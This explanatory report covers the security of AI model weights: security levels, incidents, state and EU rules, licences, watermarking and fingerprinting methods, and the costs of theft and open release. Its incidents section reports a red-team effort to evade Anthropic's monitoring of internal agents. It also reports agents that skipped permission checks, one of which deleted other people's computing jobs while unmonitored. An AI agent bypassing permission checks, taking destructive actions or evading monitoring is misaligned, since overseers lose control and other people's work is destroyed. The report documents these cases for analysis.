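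The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with capabilities rated "High", but doesn't tie this to a RAND level. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers, introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms, and begun blocking any internet connection that hadn't been approved. If the report is right, OpenAI uses several of the measures that RAND recommends for SL3 and above, though it's unclear from the report how many machines they cover.

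Google DeepMind ties its policy most closely to RAND's scheme. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and the framework doesn't give the level Google's own systems have reached.

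### What tests and incidents have shown

Outsiders have little evidence for judging these policies. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that a few were much further behind. Her estimate was based on conversations with the companies and is now a year and a half old. Anthropic's more recent statements are consistent with it. According to ai.rud.is, the company wrote in August 2026 that no leading developer, itself included, could withstand state attackers using new combinations of flaws. A developer that can't withstand such attackers hasn't reached SL5 and probably hasn't reached SL4.

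The published tests and incidents concern systems near the weights more than the weights themselves. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many of other people's computing jobs. None of the agents were monitored, so the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents,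 but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure at the company's suppliers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and ended the access within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't reach the weights, which may be because the controls on the file worked or because they never tried to get past them.

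In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider the errors a significant danger with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. In its roadmap, the company aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, and warns that it can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

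Anthropic looks worse than its competitors in these accounts partly because it publishes more about its failures. A company that reported no incidents could have better security or could disclose less.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules about securing weights, but none requires developers to meet a particular level on RAND's scale. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. They may leave out details to protect their trade secrets or security.

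The law lets each developer decide how much to promise in its framework, but a developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report under this rule that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model.

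New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law and likewise requires developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. Developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the buildings and machines that house them. A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

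A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. The code also lists measures that resemble RAND's. Signatories should keep a register of every place where they store weights, encrypt the files, restrict and check the interfaces to them, vet people who have access, and bring in outside experts to test the defences. They may use other measures if these achieve the same goal. The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

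METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from this code, with placeholders for a real company's details. A company could therefore produce a respectable document fairly easily, and regulators would have to examine its systems to learn whether it follows the document. The code is stricter about thefts than California's law. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt.

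## What can a licence forbid, and how is copying proved?

A company earns money from a model by letting outsiders use it, so it also depends on their promises. They may agree to API terms, sign a contract for a copy of the weights, or download an open-weight model under a licence. If someone breaks the promise, the owner may have to prove that a suspect model was derived from its own.

### API terms

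Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business that uses Claude through the API owns the answers it gets, but may not use the service to train competing models or help anyone else do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from building models that compete with the service and from trying to extract or replicate the weights. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had a similar ban on competing models, with some exceptions, and OpenAI kept the ban in a version for US government buyers approved in April 2026.

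These terms bind only the customer who accepted them. If a Chinese developer buys a million of Claude's answers from a reseller, the reseller has broken Anthropic's terms, but the developer may never have agreed to them. The same goes for someone who trains a model on answers other people posted online.

Anthropic's quickest remedy is to suspend the account. It can also seek damages from an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision is binding, or ask a court to order the customer to stop. But its terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At ordinary prices, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers would have cost roughly $240,000, so Anthropic could recover about that much at most under these terms. The limit applies to both sides, and Anthropic probably values it more as protection against its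 customers' claims.

California law stops companies from using a contract to limit their liability for deliberate injury. But the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can still limit damages for a simple breach of contract. To recover more than the limit, Anthropic would have to show that the customer had also broken another duty, for example by committing fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar 12-month limit, but lifts it for wilful misconduct, which could well cover a distiller who opens hundreds of false accounts.

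Breaking a contract usually gives the other party a claim for compensation, but it is not in itself a crime. The compensation may be small when the breach consists of distilling a competitor's model. Variant's *License to Distill*, an investor's legal analysis, however, takes Anthropic's complaint about "illicitly" extracted capabilities to mean that such distillation is illegal.

### Contracts for a copy of the weights

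A customer that runs a model on its own machines accepts stricter terms. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover models that customers get through a cloud provider or reseller. If the customer can access the weights, it must protect them at least as carefully as its own secrets of similar sensitivity, and report any unauthorised access immediately. The customer may not extract anything from the model except its answers, or distribute the model as a separate product without permission.

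When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy on its own machines, including any version it has fine-tuned, and certify that it has done so. A hospital that spent a year adapting a model to its records would therefore lose the adapted model.

Mistral can't see what customers do with its models on their own infrastructure, so it reserves the right to audit those customers once a year, with ten business days' notice (Mistral AI, 2026). If it finds unauthorised copies, it can charge for them or order the customer to destroy them. A customer who breaks the restrictions or the duty of confidentiality also faces no limit on damages, unlike Anthropic's API customers. That makes sense because a leaked file can cost Mistral far more than the customer paid.

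OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a shorter set of rules for software that customers install on their own systems. Customers may not modify the software or pass it on, and must delete all copies when their right to use it ends. The rules cover code, data and other material, but don't mention weights specifically.

### Open-weight licences

An open-weight licence lets people keep and change the file, so its conditions mostly concern credit and large businesses.

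| Licence | Main condition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Get a separate licence from Meta | The company had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release |
| Kimi K2 | Display "Kimi K2" prominently in the product | The product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use | The company sells access to models, and its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months |
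| Plain MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Someone distributes a copy |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as fraud. Meta can end the licence if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. Earlier versions had a clause like those in API terms. Llama 3's licence banned using the model or its answers to improve any other large language model, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this but required developers who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

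The MIT software licence is short and widely used, and it lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the material (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). Moonshot used this text for Kimi K2 and added the display condition. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company stopped calling its licence "modified MIT" with K3, whose weights it released in July 2026.

Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the K3 threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore publish the weights and still ask for payment from the companies most likely to compete with its own service. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. The matching prices suggest that providers may have signed agreements with Moonshot, though they could also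 have copied its prices.

### When a stranger finds the file

A contract generally affects only the people who make it, as an American appeals court explained in 1996. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on CDs with a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold the listings online. The court assumed that ProCD had no copyright in the listings but enforced the licence because Zeidenberg had accepted it. It added that "strangers may do as they please", so the licence would not bind someone who found the CD in the street.

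A person who downloads leaked weights is in much the same position. Mistral can sue the customer who leaked the file, but the downloader has no contract with Mistral, so the owner needs a right that applies to everyone. Trade secret law may help while the weights are still secret, but American copyright probably doesn't cover them.

The doubt about copyright also weakens open-weight licences. In 2008 another American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, even if the software is free. The copyright owner can therefore sue people who never agreed to a contract. If the weights have no copyright, breaking the licence is not infringement, and the owner has to show that the user agreed to a contract. That is easier if the user clicked "accept" on Meta's website than if they got the file from a friend. Trade secret law doesn't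 help, because the owner has published the weights.

A court may refuse to enforce a contract even if someone has accepted it. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts, partly because X's terms would have given it something like a private copyright over them. A distiller could try the same argument about a model's answers, although the ProCD ruling weighs against it.

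### A watermark in the weights

An owner who marks each copy differently can find out which customer leaked one. Mistral AI tells customers who receive weights that it uses watermarks to trace them. If a copy leaks, the watermark lets Mistral claim damages from the customer who received it, even if it can do nothing about the strangers who downloaded the file.

The owner hides a message by changing many weights very slightly:

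1. It writes a short message, such as a customer number, in ones and zeros, and adds spare digits that can correct errors.
2. For each digit, it uses a secret key to choose a group of weights and a pattern of pluses and minuses.
3. It moves each weight slightly up or down according to the pattern. To store a zero instead of a one, it reverses the pattern.
4. To read the message later, it multiplies the weights in each group by the pattern and takes the average. The original values mostly cancel out, but the small changes add up.

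Suppose a group has R weights whose values typically vary by σ. Their average would vary by about σ/√R by chance. If the owner moves each weight by 6σ/√R, the mark is six times as large as that variation. With 10,000 weights, each moves by only 6% of σ.

Brown and colleagues used this kind of watermark to store 128 digits recording when and where a copy came from. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the digits were wrong, and the spare digits were enough to correct every error. But that is a small amount of fine-tuning, and they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark.

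To read such a mark, the owner needs the suspect model's weights. If the weights are not public, the owner may need a court to order the other company to hand them over.

### A watermark in the answers

Another kind of watermark changes a model's choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

1. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens.
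2. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.
3. The model chooses a token as usual. It picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would, but can still pick a red one when the sentence needs it.
4. Someone with the key can later recreate the divisions and count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Suppose a text contains 130. The test measures how far this is from the expected number:

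z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would contain this many green tokens if their tokens were independent. Repeated phrases can violate this assumption, so a careful tester counts each repeated phrase only once.

This mark can also reveal distillation. A student model trained on marked answers may become slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens. The owner can test for this without access to the student's weights, by sending it many prompts and counting the green tokens in its answers.

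### Ten secret questions

An owner can also train a model to give particular answers to secret questions, such as replying "walnut" to a meaningless string of words. Researchers often call these planted answers fingerprints, but they are watermarks in the sense that the owner put them there on purpose.

Suppose an owner has ten such questions, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer one time in ten. If the answers are independent, the chance that it would match all ten is:

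(1/10)¹⁰ = 1/10,000,000,000

That is a chance of one in ten billion. Even eight or more matches would be strong evidence, since an unrelated model would produce that many about once in 2.7 million attempts.

The calculation fails if one cause can produce several matches. The questions may be so similar that a model which gives one expected answer will probably give the rest. Or the two models may have trained on the same website or learned from the same teacher model. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 has trained on a page that lists all ten questions and answers. The chance of ten matches is then at least one in 1,000, which is ten million times higher than the simple calculation gives.

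The owner can also mislead itself by choosing the questions after seeing the suspect model's answers. If it tries 1,000 questions and keeps the ten that match, those matches are very weak evidence of copying. It should choose the questions before testing the suspect model, give a sealed copy to someone independent, and put the same questions to many unrelated models to measure how often their answers match by chance.

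### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses traits the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to plan ahead. One good candidate is the order of a model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Training starts from random numbers, so neuron 17 in one model would resemble neuron 17 in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning a copy, however, leaves most neurons where they were.

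Sally Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Compare each neuron in model A with the neuron in the same position in model B, and calculate an overall similarity score.
2. Shuffle A's neurons at random and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. If the original order scores higher than every shuffled order, the chance of this happening with independently trained models is one in 1,000.

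The result doesn't depend on what data either company used, which avoids a weakness of secret questions. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They designed another test for models with different architectures, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024 three young developers, two of them students at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said they had trained it for under $500 and it rivalled much larger models. Within days, users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest had released earlier that month. Llama3-V's code looked like MiniCPM's with some names changed, and its weights ran in MiniCPM's software once someone had renamed them to match.

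The developers replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. But Llama3-V, like MiniCPM, could read ancient characters on bamboo slips held by Tsinghua. The Chinese team had trained its model to read them with data it had scanned and labelled itself and had not published.

The MiniCPM team tested both models on 1,000 images of these characters and published the results on GitHub. The models gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time, while other pairs of models built on Llama 3 never agreed. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and both were wrong on 182 of the images.

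If the mistakes were independent, the models would both be wrong on only about 46 images (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). This comparison overstates the evidence, because some characters are hard for any model to read. The identical wrong answers are stronger evidence. The two models were both right on 752 images but gave the same answer on about 870, so they must have made the same mistake roughly 118 times. An ancient character can be misread in many ways, so two models trained separately would be unlikely to choose the same wrong answer so often.

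On June 3 the two Stanford students apologised to the MiniCPM team and withdrew Llama3-V. They said that the third developer had written the code and that they had failed to check whether it was original. The MiniCPM team got this admission within days, without going to court. It had an unusually good fingerprint, because its model had a skill that nobody else could have taught Llama3-V from public data.

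### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model was harder to settle. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. On July 4 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

HonestAGI measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention, the part that decides which earlier tokens matter most. This gave each model a curve running from its first layer to its last. The curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The group argued that further training changes individual weights but mostly preserves this curve.

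Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of its code drew on open-source projects and said it had followed their licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of copying from other companies' models, but nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity or account.

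Critics also questioned the method. A reply on GitHub reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 between other pairs of models from different companies, including Baichuan2-13B and two Qwen models. If unrelated models often score 0.87, a score of 0.927 is much weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The curves may be alike because developers use similar designs and training methods. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so the 48 layers in each model aren't 48 independent data points.

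HonestAGI would have had a stronger case if it had compared hundreds of pairs of unrelated models and shown that almost none scored above 0.9. Huawei could have defended itself better by letting independent experts examine its training logs and early versions of the weights. No court or independent body has ruled on the dispute.

Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets companies build on a model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. So Huawei was free to use the weights even if HonestAGI was right. The accusation was mainly that Huawei had taken credit for someone else's training.

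### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it had started from. After a user noticed an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5", Cursor acknowledged that it had started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. Moonshot said Cursor's use of the model was authorised through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI. The internal name revealed the model's origin faster than any statistical test could have, but a company that wanted to hide the origin could easily have changed the name.

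### Do the marks survive?

Most buyers and thieves will change a model before using it, so a mark is useful only if it survives those changes. Fine-tuning seems to be the easiest change for a mark to survive. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs in a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and many of the pairs still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. With so many pairs, an owner can also reveal a few in a dispute and keep the rest secret.

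Fingerprints based on the weights can survive larger changes. *AWM* (2025), by Boyi Zeng and colleagues, tested one on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs. Developers had trained some of the related models much further, and had cut down or expanded others. The method classified all 150 pairs correctly, but with only 90 unrelated pairs tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an owner who checked 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly accuse the developers of about 30.

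Merging a marked model with unmarked ones can weaken the mark. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Tianshuo Cong and colleagues (2024) found that planted questions and answers survived merging, but the watermark they tested in the weights did not. An owner could use both kinds of mark, since a change that destroys one may leave the other intact.

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the student model has its own weights. A watermark in the original model's answers is more likely to work. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) detected the watermark in student models when as little as 5% of their training text carried it, with a chance of a false alarm below one in 100,000. The test is much easier if the owner can examine the student's weights or knows which answers it learned from, but an American company that suspects a rival in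 China usually can't do the first and doesn't know the second.

Most of these results come from cases where nobody was trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues deliberately attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated them all while keeping the models useful. Other researchers have removed the watermarks that distilled models inherit from the original. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a model is original, but a match can still be strong evidence if the owner has measured how often unrelated models match by chance.

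## Is keeping the weights secret worth its cost?

How much a company should spend on keeping its weights secret depends on what a thief would do with them and how soon competitors would have an equally good model anyway. Secrecy also disadvantages people outside the company, such as scientists who want to examine the model and customers who would rather run it themselves.

### What a thief gains

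Selling access to a stolen model would probably be a poor business, since the thief would need chips, engineers and customers. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer chips and would serve fewer people. If the owner hadn't yet released the model, it could release it and undercut the thief. Banerjee thinks another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but doubts that weights are worth much if free models are only a few months behind.

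*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a future in which theft pays even less because developers have stopped increasing the computing used for training and instead improve their models by doing more calculation for each answer. Stolen weights would then save a thief only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of a given quality as chips and methods improve. Weights that cost $400 million to recreate today would cost $100 million in a year and $25 million in two. But the computing used for training hasn't levelled off. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much to train as GPT-4.

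A state that wants a model for its own agencies doesn't need customers, and it can run the model on far fewer chips than a public service needs. Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that its owner uses internally but hasn't released, especially if the model speeds up AI research. A country that is behind could use such a model to build its own next model sooner.

Criminals may want a version of the model without safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves don't have the reputation, legal duties or commercial interests that encourage a developer to release its models safely. Some thieves might publish the weights because they believe AI should be free. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, since admitting to the theft would damage its relations with other countries.

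| Thief's aim | Main cost to the owner | Main cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access | Some lost sales | Small, unless the service has no safeguards |
| Use it privately as a state | Perhaps no lost sales | Spying, hacking or help with weapons |
| Remove the safeguards | Damage to its reputation | Fraud and cyberattacks |
| Speed up AI research | A competitor catches up sooner | Developers may race and take less care |
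| Publish the file | Its whole lead over other companies | Anyone can misuse the model, though honest users gain too |

The owner's losses can therefore be very different from the public's. A spy agency might do great harm with its copy even if the company loses no customers.

### How long does a model stay ahead?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a country could lose "potentially years of technological advantage" if a rival stole its best weights. That estimate looks too high if the rival is China, whose companies already publish models that are only months behind.

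Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a closed model had scored as well as the best open-weight one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

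Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, so its size depends on when it is measured.

Other tests mostly give longer gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in the same kind of skill at six to seven months.

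The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are.

These figures cover only released models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so a thief who got into a company's network might gain a longer lead than the published gap.

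The owner's closest competitors are usually other companies that keep their weights secret. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, with margins of error of several points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. None of the three companies had much of a lead over the others, but all sold something better than the free models. If someone had published GPT-5.5's weights, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have lost sales.

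The price of a given level of skill also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cheapest models at each level of skill on difficult science questions. The price fell by a factor of 31 per year at the highest level and 1.7 at the lowest. A model can therefore lose much of its value within a year even if it stays secret.

### What would a theft cost?

Suppose a company earns an extra $1 billion a month because nobody else has a model as good, and its rivals will catch up in eight months. If a theft on the first day ended that advantage immediately, it would cost the company up to $8 billion. A theft after six months would cost up to $2 billion, since only two months of the advantage would remain. If rivals needed only four months to catch up, a theft on the first day would cost up to $4 billion, and a theft after six months would cost nothing.

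The numbers are invented but not absurdly large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion, or over $5 billion a month. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that revenue depends on having a better model than anyone else.

In practice the advantage would probably shrink gradually. If the extra earnings fell steadily from $1 billion a month to zero over eight months, a first-day theft would cost up to $4 billion, and a theft after six months up to $250 million. Both figures are too high if the thief keeps the model private, or if the owner soon replaces it with a better one. But they leave out the loss of customers who stop trusting the company with their data, and all the harm to the public.

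The same numbers can help a company decide how much protection to buy. Suppose better security would cut the chance of a first-day theft from 15% to 5%, but would delay the model by a month while rivals kept working. With a constant advantage of $1 billion a month, the expected saving is:

(0.15 − 0.05) × $8 billion = $800 million

The delay costs $1 billion, so the company would do better financially to accept the risk. The public might well prefer the delay, because the company wouldn't pay for the damage if criminals used its model to attack a hospital. Anthropic put off training a base model for over a month to improve its security, so it may have thought the risk was larger than in this example, or given some weight to harm it wouldn't pay for.

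### Why some companies give their weights away

A company that publishes its weights gives up this advantage and tries to earn money in other ways. Moonshot sells its own API service and requires large companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and rents out cloud computers that customers can run them on. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells chips to run them on.

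Publishing the weights can also improve the next model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Alibaba can learn from this work without paying for it.

It is less clear that giving weights away is profitable. Brookings, an American think tank, finds that closed American companies earn far more directly from the use of their models. In December 2025 Stanford HAI called the long-term prospects of the Chinese companies' business strategies uncertain. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models but have paid their developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

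Users clearly gain from open weights. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, without sending patients' records to an outside company.

Users who download a model also become more independent, because the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days in June 2026, customers had no copies of their own to use instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom commercial services might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without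 a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but these uses do depend on people having the model themselves.

### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI models. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

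Airbnb told the committees that it uses a version of Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

The chairmen argue that Chinese developers can charge so little because the state helps them absorb heavy losses, and that terms will become stricter once customers depend on them. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require suppliers to list the models in their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery, who agrees that companies will ignore security to save money.

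The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Stricter terms for a new model wouldn't stop either company from using the old one. The chairmen are more convincing when they warn that ordinary tests may miss flaws or biases in a model's behaviour, because running the model on an American server doesn't remove them.

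Critics had made their case that summer, when people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models. Nearly 200 start-ups said banning Chinese models would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that openly shared technology is secure and helps the economy grow. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported with approval (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia has an obvious interest because it sells chips to people who run these models.

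These objections apply less well to the chairmen's proposals, which stop short of a general ban. The chairmen are worried about who publishes the weights and want American companies to publish more of them, so they also propose giving American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

Compartments slow research within a company, and keeping methods secret also slows research elsewhere. Keeping the weights private makes it harder for outside scientists to study a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a system that turns text into text by a hidden procedure, which may include several models and other programs. If a scientist repeats an experiment and gets a different result, they may not know whether the developer has changed the model or a filter around it.

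A scientist who has the weights can see the probability of every possible next token and repeat an experiment years later. Some of AISI's safety research requires this access. But the weights don't show how the developer trained the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that a widely used definition of open source requires.

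Secrecy also lets a few companies decide who uses the best models, at what price and for which purposes, and a government can control access by pressuring those companies. Publishing the weights weakens this control without ending it. Most people couldn't afford the chips to run a large model and would still pay a company to do it, but they could choose between companies, as users of Kimi K3 already can.

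### Releases that nobody can undo

AISI points out that a company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The two chairmen estimate that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

Open-weight models can already be used to build cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks that autumn.

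Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but hospitals can't. Keeping the most capable models closed gives hospitals more time. AISI says defenders can use the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up to prepare with help from the closed ones.

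A developer can also allow some outside scrutiny without giving anyone the weights. AISI tests closed models, and METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. A developer could go further and let scientists run their own programs on its servers and study the model's internal calculations, with limits on outgoing data to stop them copying the weights. This would meet some of the scientists' needs, but the developer would choose who got access and could retire the model before anyone else had checked the results.

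Another compromise is to publish a model once its advantage has gone. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2, about a year after the model came out. In the example with an eight-month lead, a company that waited a year would give up little revenue, and people could already download an equally capable model. The company would still need to check for dangerous skills, such as hacking, before releasing the weights, because a model that is behind overall may be ahead in one of them.
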